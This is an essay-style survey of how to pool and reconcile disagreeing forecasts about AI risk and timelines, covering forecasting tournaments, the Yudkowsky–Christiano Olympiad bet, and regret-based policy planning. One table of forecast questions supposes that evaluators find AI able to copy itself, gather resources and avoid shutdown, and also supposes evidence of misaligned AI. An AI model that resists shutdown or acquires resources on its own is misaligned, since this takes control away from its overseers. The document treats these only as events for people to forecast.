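One person can also aggregate alone, by looking at a decision from several perspectives. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by Karnofsky for the charity evaluator he co-founded, contrasts two styles of reasoning. A sequence thinker builds one chain of assumptions, makes a best guess about each and accepts the result. Carlsmith's six premises have this form. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives recommend, including expert opinion and the record of similar decisions, and limits the weight given to any uncertain perspective.

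Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research to make space colonisation more likely. His sequence thinker cuts the estimated value of the space charity by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75, 80 and 95 percent for other reasons. Together, these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the original estimate was so large that the space charity still comes out ahead. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but notices that the more trustworthy considerations favour vaccines.

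Karnofsky's main worry is that a single wrong number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Hanson once defended paying to have one's body frozen after death, in the hope of later revival, by listing ten conditions and giving each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If the right probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a condition that unlikely, his estimate would be far too high. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and prevent any one from dominating.

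Cluster thinking is a way of making decisions, not a rule for pooling probabilities. Karnofsky claims that it leads to better decisions and says that people can use it without settling what they believe. One drawback that matters for AI is that cluster thinkers, who demand stronger evidence for stranger conclusions, can be slow to accept strange conclusions that are true. He says that he at first resisted other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later found that they were better researched than he had thought. He recommends sequence thinking for finding and testing new ideas, and thinks the world needs more of it, but recommends cluster thinking for most final decisions.

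### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky attacked the habit of deferring to experts. He argued that whether to trust them depends on their incentives, which one can examine case by case. His main example was the Bank of Japan. Although he was no economist, he had believed for some time that the bank's tight monetary policy was greatly slowing the country's growth. The bank later changed its policy, and he says the economy improved. He thought his confidence had been reasonable, because the bank's officials gained nothing personally from getting the policy right, and some economists had explained the mistake in public. A rule of always deferring to the most senior experts would have prevented him from recognizing the mistake.

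Yudkowsky didn't recommend distrusting experts in general. He thought an amateur has almost no chance of predicting a share price better than the market, because anyone who can do so gets rich. A commenter on LessWrong, where Lewis posted his essay under the name Thrasymachus, warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty.

Lewis answers this kind of argument by asking, "How are you better?" Showing that experts are biased isn't enough, because the critic may have the same bias and know less. Even if one group of experts is hopeless, another may know more than the critic. He accepts that mavericks are sometimes right, but thinks they are wrong more often. He compares the best of them to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. A good maverick's dissent is therefore a reason to be less confident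 in the consensus, but not to abandon it.

Yudkowsky's record on AI fits that description fairly well. He was sceptical of mid-century timelines when they were common, and forecasts have since moved toward his view, but he was wrong to dismiss neural networks. Still, his point about incentives can help a modest forecaster decide how much weight to give each source. Company staff see unreleased systems but may profit from excitement about them, while academics who answer a survey have little reason to think hard about dates.

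If everyone deferred, nobody would produce new evidence. Lewis proposes that people develop and argue for their own views but act on the combined one. He quotes Scott Sumner, an economist known for criticising central banks, who thinks people like himself should look for the truth independently of the consensus. But Sumner says that if they became dictators, they should carry out the consensus policy instead of their own.

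### Who is counted

Whoever chooses the forecasters can largely determine the pooled forecast, and nobody has a neutral list of whom to include. If a fourth forecaster joins the original three and says 1 percent, the linear pool falls from 24 to 18 percent and the geometric pool from 11 to 6 percent. If the fourth says 60 percent instead, the linear pool rises to 33 percent and the geometric pool to 18 percent. Using the median reduces the influence of a few extreme forecasters, but it doesn't help when most of the panel errs in the same direction. The median forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about threats to humanity, erred in this way on AI progress.

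Lewis gives a historical example of this problem. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have denied that anyone would soon make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. The physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. To know which group to believe, an outsider had to know that the question was about physics. Lewis suggests looking at which way people's opinions move when the groups talk to each other, or at what third parties do after hearing both. In this case, the American and German governments took the physicists seriously. These clues are useful, but he admits that following them begins to look like taking an inside view.

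A forecaster can at least show how much the choice of panel matters by reporting a pooled figure for each of several plausible panels. If AI researchers, tournament forecasters and company staff give similar answers, the choice matters less, though the panels may share errors. If their answers are far apart, a single pooled number leaves out an important disagreement.

### Averages that describe no coherent world

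Another complaint is that a pool can imply things that none of its members believe. Suppose an optimist gives a 90 percent chance to solving the technical problems of AI safety and 90 percent to governments reaching a treaty, while a pessimist gives 10 percent to each. Both think the outcomes are independent, so the optimist gives 81 percent to getting both and the pessimist 1 percent. The linear pool gives 50 percent to each outcome and 41 percent to both, rather than the 25 percent that independence would imply.

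This makes sense for someone who doesn't know whom to believe, even though it looks incoherent. If the technical problems are solvable, the optimist is more likely to be right in general, so a treaty becomes more likely too. Dietrich and List also doubt that a pool should always preserve independence, since a judgment that two events are independent may be accidental and not based on insight into their causes.

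The objection is stronger against anyone who reduces the pool to one number and plans around it. Suppose one model's forecast for the arrival of AI centers on 2030 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Under an equal mixture, the median is 2045, but the probability that AI arrives between 2040 and 2050 is less than one in a thousand. Although the mixture is reasonable to believe, a plan designed for 2045 would fit neither forecast. Averaging also doesn't test whatever assumption put the two models 30 years apart, and someone who found evidence about that assumption could improve on any choice of weights.

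## The case for reconciling the models

Two forecasters who disagree can look for the belief that separates them instead of averaging their answers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't. They disagree only because Alice gives that kind of growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent.

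The linear pool of their forecasts is 20.5 percent, but by 2030 either both forecasters will be at 90 percent or both will be below 1 percent. Someone who knows why the forecasts differ can start collecting evidence about growth now and replace both forecasts once the answer is known, rather than doing little except averaging the two totals. The growth question is a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

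Looking for cruxes can also improve a model even if the two sides never agree. Titotal's critique led Lifland to admit mistakes that averaging their two forecasts would have left in place.

### Aumann's theorem

A 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that honest, rational people should always be able to reach agreement. Aumann proved that two people will give an event the same probability if they started from the same prior, both update by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

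The proof assumes it is common knowledge that one person gives an event a probability of 80 percent and another gives it 40. In every situation that this common knowledge leaves open, the first person has private evidence that leads to 80 percent, since otherwise the figure would not be common knowledge. The event's average probability across these situations, weighted by the prior, is therefore 80 percent. The same reasoning about the second person gives 40 percent, for the same situations and the same prior. The event can't have both probabilities, so one of the conditions must be false.

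The theorem doesn't require people to settle on a probability between their starting estimates. In Finney's example of the two coins, both people start at 50 percent and end up certain.

All three conditions fail in disputes about AI. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and the assumption is especially doubtful here. If one forecaster starts from the history of electricity and another from the extinction of other apes, they disagree before they look at any evidence about AI.

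According to the paper, people also probably can't easily make their honest probabilities common knowledge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a clear example in a forecasting tournament, where the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. The theorem also assumes that each person has worked out everything that follows from their evidence and trusts the other to have done the same. Nobody reasons that perfectly, and even the builders of a model with 33 parameters haven't worked out all its implications.

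Under Aumann's agreement theorem, a disagreement about AI that survives discussion must come from different priors, from evidence or opinions that people haven't managed to share, or from mistakes in reasoning. The disagreement doesn't show that anyone is dishonest, but the theorem is still useful for finding its source.

### A bet on the mathematics Olympiad

In a long written exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a way to test their disagreement about AI takeoff. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through several years of visible, accelerating growth, while Yudkowsky expected an abrupt jump with little warning. They struggled to find a near-term event to which they assigned clearly different odds. The best test they found was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025.

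In their bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad, Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. Christiano had started below 4 percent and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, as he explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted the bet to depend on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

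In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast (at least 16 percent) as on Christiano's (8 percent). That is one bit of evidence, the credit Christiano had promised him in advance. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky about 67 percent of the weight on questions like this one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 / 84, and Christiano's share would have risen only to 52 percent. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's 2022 post about the bet, compared such credit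 to winnings in a prediction market, where people who have won more carry more weight.

The outcome is stronger evidence about timelines than about takeoff. Progress came sooner than Christiano expected, and he had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, which doubles the odds. But someone who expects fast, smooth progress would also have predicted the medal, and the path to it looks fairly smooth, roughly as Christiano expected. AI had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier. OpenAI's announcement lists four mathematics tests that its models had passed in turn, with problems that take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes.

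An easier target, such as a bronze medal, might not have made a better bet. Someone who expects progress in jumps can give 16 percent to gold without giving much more to bronze, so the two forecasts for bronze could have been as close as those for gold.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, tried to get many more people to agree through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

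The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 any time soon, so for distant dates they rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns that nobody knows whether people who are better at this also forecast the distant future more accurately.

These were the median forecasts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive:

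| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29 people) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants.

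Different timelines explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone expected such AI by 2070.

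The people most and least worried about AI also agreed about much of the near future. One commenter on the announcement quotes the tournament report's finding of surprisingly high agreement between them on 45 shorter-run questions. But people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give them for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. That suggests a general belief about how fragile civilisation is, which arguments about AI would do little to change.

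Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the future. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This is suggestive, but someone could reasonably make the same forecasts if they think the danger starts only once AI surpasses people.

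Participants also blamed the format. They exchanged written comments with teammates they mostly knew only by username, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament showed that this kind of discussion didn't produce agreement, but a smaller, more intensive discussion might have.

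### Three forecasters and one kind of model

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts about remote jobs in a three-hour written conversation moderated by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Ord later suggested mixing these three forecasts.

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed about most of the mechanism. Both based their forecasts on effective compute, and both pictured the first transformative systems as language models turned into agents. Cotra had also come to share Kokotajlo's doubts that training would have to consist mostly of long tasks, an assumption that had raised the compute requirement in her 2020 report. He thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and add a few long ones.

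She still expected more obstacles than he did. Language models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples, they failed on strange inputs, and companies had been slow to turn them into useful products. Kokotajlo accepted that the slow progress on products had surprised him, but he thought it would delay AI by only a few years. They agreed that they differed over quantities, not the general picture.

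The model made that difference look larger because it included a slowdown in the growth of computation. In 2023 developers could still train much bigger systems by spending more, but Cotra expected that after three or four years they would have to wait for new chip factories. She gave a 25 percent chance that AI could do the remote jobs before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A small disagreement about how much computation is needed can therefore shift a lot of probability from before the slowdown to after it, and put two medians years apart.

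Cotra and Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had made too little allowance for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take. He answered that the fallacy affects people who imagine a series of steps, not people who extend a trend, and that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for it. But his early date came partly from imagining steps. He could easily picture AI arriving in 2025, so he had doubled the wait and said 2027. He was right to distinguish the two methods, but he had no record of similar forecasts to show that doubling was enough.

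Erdil's disagreement was different. He gave a 50 percent chance that, in 30 years, he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of that, his forecast would be close to Cotra's. If the model was wrong in an important way, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and expected it to take much longer.

A rough calculation shows how this doubt could turn 13 years into 40. Suppose Cotra's distribution gives an 80 percent chance within 40 years, and the alternative gives 20 percent. With half the weight on each, the chance within 40 years is:

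0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

Erdil reached a median 27 years later than Cotra's without needing to dispute any of her inputs. Choosing between them requires asking how often models of this kind include the considerations that matter, which is a question about a reference class of models.

The conversation produced one possible test. Suppose developers train an AI on several kinds of video game, then show it a kind it has never seen, and it plays decently after an hour. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would move his timelines substantially closer to Cotra's. Cotra would have moved hers towards Kokotajlo's, because she would have seen such flexible learning as a sign that progress would be fast. Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux, because he thought AI could speed up its own development without this ability.

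Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario of rapid progress and asked how each stage would change everyone's probability of AGI by 2027:

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model that can also use a screen | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that can play some new games | 70% | 50% | 15% |
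| Late 2025: assistants that double AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would update by similar factors on two years of dramatic news, although the percentages make Erdil seem to resist the evidence. Between the first row and the one for late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds rise by a factor of 9, from 1 to 9, Cotra's by a factor of 12, and Erdil's by a factor of about 6.7. Had Erdil started at 50 percent and updated by his own factor, he would have reached 87 percent. They disagree about the result mainly because Kokotajlo's starting odds were about 16 times Erdil's.

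Erdil jumped to 95 percent in the last row because he took the scenario to mean that AI was running the laboratory by itself. He said his estimate would be far lower if AI could do only the research. The participants agreed that the stages were too vague for anyone to be sure later whether they had happened.

By early 2025 all three had commented on what had changed. Kokotajlo's forecast was still 2027. Cotra's timelines had become substantially shorter because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. Erdil had cut his median from 40 years to 30. In the future he had described as typical, AI companies would earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, but one reviewer calculated that they were on course to do so in about three. Erdil replied that AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently had improved only about as fast as he expected,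 so he didn't shorten his forecast in proportion.

Events had changed their minds more than the conversation had, but the conversation made the changes easier to interpret because Cotra and Erdil could say which expectation had failed and how much depended on it. Cotra also noticed a result that pointed the other way: the AI assistants she had expected by then, which could book flights and do the shopping, hadn't arrived. She said that if they had, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. He had never expected them so early, so their absence gave him little reason to change his forecast.

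### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, a few months before the three-way conversation, to answer the complaints about its tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results the following year. They recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and suggested many of the concerned participants.

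The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

At the start, the concerned group's median forecast of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.10 percent. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. The discussion explained little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them saying it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release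 of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. But after eight weeks, it is hard to argue that the sceptics hadn't heard the case for concern.

The researchers then checked whether the camps disagreed because they expected different things by 2030. The table gives some of the median answers:

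| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned) | Chance of it (sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (concerned) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Evidence of misaligned AI | 40% | 1% | 20% | 0.25% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |

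The camps expected similar progress in coding, but very different amounts of dangerous behaviour. Even if they agreed that one of these events would happen, they would remain far apart on the risk. Alice and Bob's disagreement disappears once they know about economic growth, but no single question resolved the real participants' disagreement.

The best crux was the one about evaluators. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. The effect is small partly because people with very low estimates have to expect that most news will leave those estimates where they are. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later rising to 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

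The finding would still matter a great deal if it came, because it would multiply the sceptics' median tenfold. The researchers also asked about only one event at a time. Several surprises together might close more of the gap than any one alone, but we can't tell from the study how much more.

The two camps disagreed more about the longer run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a median probability of 90 percent and the concerned group 88 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 percent, compared with the concerned group's 40 percent. So the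 sceptics did not think AI was safe, but they thought the worst of the danger would probably come much later and that killing everyone would be hard.

(That last belief is not the whole story either. On whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity by 2100, the medians were 32 and 1 percent.)

The results look less unusual beside those of other projects in which scientific opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many valued learning when each theory held, even though neither side had won. Most scientific opponents can also run an experiment together, which isn't possible when the disagreement is about the year 2100.

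### Agreement on everything except the forecast

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined the *AI 2027* team in writing down what they already agreed on, without trying to settle on a probability. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

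The statement shows that the two camps' slogans exaggerated their differences, since "normal" described a period that both expected. It does not resolve their main dispute, which is whether strong AGI is likely to arrive within a few years. It was also easy to agree to, because it is conditional and neither side had to give up a forecast to sign it. But onlookers can learn from it which question to study, and it commits both sides to recognising the same event as important if it happens.

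### Where the remaining gap lies

The attempts don't support a single explanation of why forecasters disagree. Kokotajlo and Erdil had very different expectations for the next four years, and most of that difference was already in their starting odds. The camps in the institute's project expected similar progress in coding but disagreed about AI's behaviour and everything after 2030.

Both disputes stem from a question about the burden of proof. Erdil was wary of arguments with wild conclusions and didn't trust himself to judge them. Sceptics in the institute's project similarly doubted arguments with many theoretical steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Each starting point is again a reference class,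 and after eight weeks of discussion the two groups had not agreed on how to choose between them.

Both sides used the same form of argument. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. A concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. As with Carlsmith's premises, breaking the other side's outcome into steps makes it look unlikely. A person's forecast then depends largely on which outcome they assume by default, and new facts about AI coding won't change that assumption.

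Social influence probably matters too. One of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' median would rise to 1 percent if superforecasters as a group updated their views. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because respected peers would have seen new evidence, which is a sensible reason to follow them. But if everyone waits for others to update first, a group can keep its view for longer than the evidence warrants.

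Even when a question won't change the participants' minds, it can help an onlooker decide whom to trust, as the Olympiad bet did. For example, the concerned group gave a 25 percent chance that evaluators would report the finding by 2030, while the sceptics gave 1 percent. An onlooker who trusts the camps equally starts with a pooled risk of about 12 percent, calculated from the camps' conditional forecasts. If evaluators report the finding, the concerned group's weight rises to 96 percent, because that group thought the finding 25 times as likely, and the pooled risk rises to about 24 percent. If they don't, the sceptics' weight rises to 57 percent and the pooled risk falls to about 10 percent. The onlooker could thus move by 12 points on a question that would narrow the gap between the camps by only about one point.

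Using near-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust assumes that people who predict 2030 well deserve more trust about 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute treats as an open question. It also requires forecasters to disagree about the near term. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so an onlooker has little reason so far to shift trust from one group to the other.

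Some participants thought the gap mattered less than its size suggests. One sceptic said that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high.

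## The case for planning without an agreed probability

If governments should adopt the same policies whether the risk is 1 percent or 25 percent, they don't need to know which figure is right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) went further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not base policy on any forecast of human extinction from AI, because these forecasts are little better than guesses and people mistake them for measurements.

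They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they don't mind researchers or companies using such figures. They object to governments relying on them to restrict people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download. A government has to justify such a restriction to the people it burdens, and they think a number without a convincing method behind it doesn't justify it.

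### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: past frequencies, deduction from a model, and personal judgement.

Car insurers estimate risk from past frequencies. Their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for their business. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it. They are largely right, but a poor reference class is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities, and governments already plan for some dangers on that basis. There is no long record of nuclear wars from which to calculate a frequency,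 for example, but nobody concludes that policy should ignore the risk.

Deduction works well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Models of AI progress rest on less certain assumptions, such as how much computation the brain performs, and even a correct date for human-level AI wouldn't show whether people could control it. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI supports this objection, because its six inputs are personal judgements even though it has the form of a deduction.

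A commenter on the essay also pointed out that a forecast of asteroid impacts can leave out human action, so a government can see what its own efforts would add. AI wouldn't exist without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that, so it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean for AI. If a forecaster's 5 percent risk already assumes that governments will respond, a government can't use the figure to decide whether to respond.

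That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

### What a track record could show

A forecaster who can't explain a probability might still earn trust by forecasting other things well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare disasters, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the Brier score, F and G would each have to make about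 a trillion forecasts before we could be 95 percent confident that F would outscore G. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, they would each need about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the 1 percent of events where G rounds up, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern independent events with less than a 1 percent chance, about 1,000 are enough. G would expect ten of those events to happen, and on average only five would. Exaggeration is therefore hard to detect, but not impossible as they claim.

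Their other, more serious doubt about track records is that skill at predicting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announces that aliens will land within a year, nobody should start preparing. A good record on a thousand unlikely floods and coups would be more relevant to AI than a record on elections, but perhaps not by much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who wrongly says zero, which encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks because, as they explain in a footnote, the score rewards people for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent should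 report about 5 percent, which is also the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions, but that is a principle about government and isn't evidence of which way the forecasts err.

### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor still list the essay among their foundational pieces in *At a glance*, a guide to their own writing. In 2025, they added that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, including whether they would help or harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which they consider a more likely source of harm.

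They also called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison partly works against them, because the 2 percent estimate was a good reason to keep measuring even though the true risk might well have turned out to be zero.

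By 2026 Narayanan was stating the limits of his view more openly. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", though he expected AI's effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that treating AI as a normal technology is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He added that this possibility did not worry him much.

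### Choosing by regret

Planners who don't agree on a probability can instead look for a *robust* policy, one that does tolerably well in every future they take seriously. One way to find such a policy is to calculate each option's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that future. The planners then pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

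Suppose a government can wait, build defences (by training inspectors, monitoring AI and protecting computer networks) or restrict AI development. The table shows each policy's score in three possible futures, with the regret in brackets. The scores are invented and include each policy's costs.

| Policy | AI stays manageable | Dangerous AI arrives gradually | Dangerous AI arrives abruptly | Largest regret |
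|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (0) | 40 (40) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Build defences | 90 (10) | 80 (0) | 30 (40) | 40 |
| Restrict | 40 (60) | 60 (20) | 70 (0) | 60 |

Building defences has the smallest maximum regret. Expected value, which multiplies each score by the probability of that future and adds the results, gives different answers to different people. Let a sceptic give the three futures probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, and a worried planner 20, 20 and 60 percent:

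| Policy | Expected value for the sceptic | Expected value for the worried planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 93.2 | 28 |
| Build defences | 88.0 | 52 |
| Restrict | 42.2 | 62 |

The sceptic and the worried planner could agree to build defences even if they can't agree on a probability. The sceptic would rather wait and the planner would rather restrict, but each gives up fairly little by building defences instead, and both much prefer that to the other's first choice.

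The regret rule has serious faults, however. It ignores how likely each future is, so a sufficiently extreme disaster can determine which option it recommends. Suppose that an abrupt arrival scores −1,000 if the government waited and −500 if it built defences, while restriction still scores 70. The largest regrets are then 1,070 for waiting, 570 for building defences and 60 for restricting, so the rule recommends restriction. It would do so even if the chance of an abrupt arrival were one in a billion. The sceptic's expected value would still be higher for building defences (77.4) than for restriction (42.2).

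Narayanan and Kapoor object to a similar result in cost-benefit analysis. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Dropping the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem and can make it worse.

The rule's recommendation can also change when someone adds an option that nobody will choose. Suppose the government could also ban advanced AI, scoring 0, 20 and 120 in the three futures, while the other policies keep their original scores. The ban's largest regret is 100, too high for it to be recommended. But its high score in the abrupt future raises the largest regret of building defences from 40 to 90, so restriction, whose largest regret is 60, becomes the recommended policy. Regret is useful for finding compromises, but it can't safely replace thinking about which futures are likely.

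### Forecasts as scenarios

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues give US officials similar advice without a formal rule. They suggest understanding the model of technological change behind each forecast and testing plans against each model, instead of averaging the dates. Safety work is urgent if existing methods only need more computing power, but governments have time to build expertise steadily if AI needs a conceptual breakthrough first. Language models drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction, so it is a weak authority on other people's findings, but readers can judge the advice on its reasoning.

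Sarma and colleagues compare planning without an agreed probability to the work of military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without waiting for analysts to agree on its likelihood. RAND has tried the approach in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes scenarios that were each both an immediate crisis and a sign of movement toward a world transformed by AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win or slow a race.

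Officials need signals for when to reconsider a plan of this kind. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and for AI that does more than half of AI research. They would also use different signals for different policies. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment, as long as governments have prepared unemployment insurance and retraining in advance.

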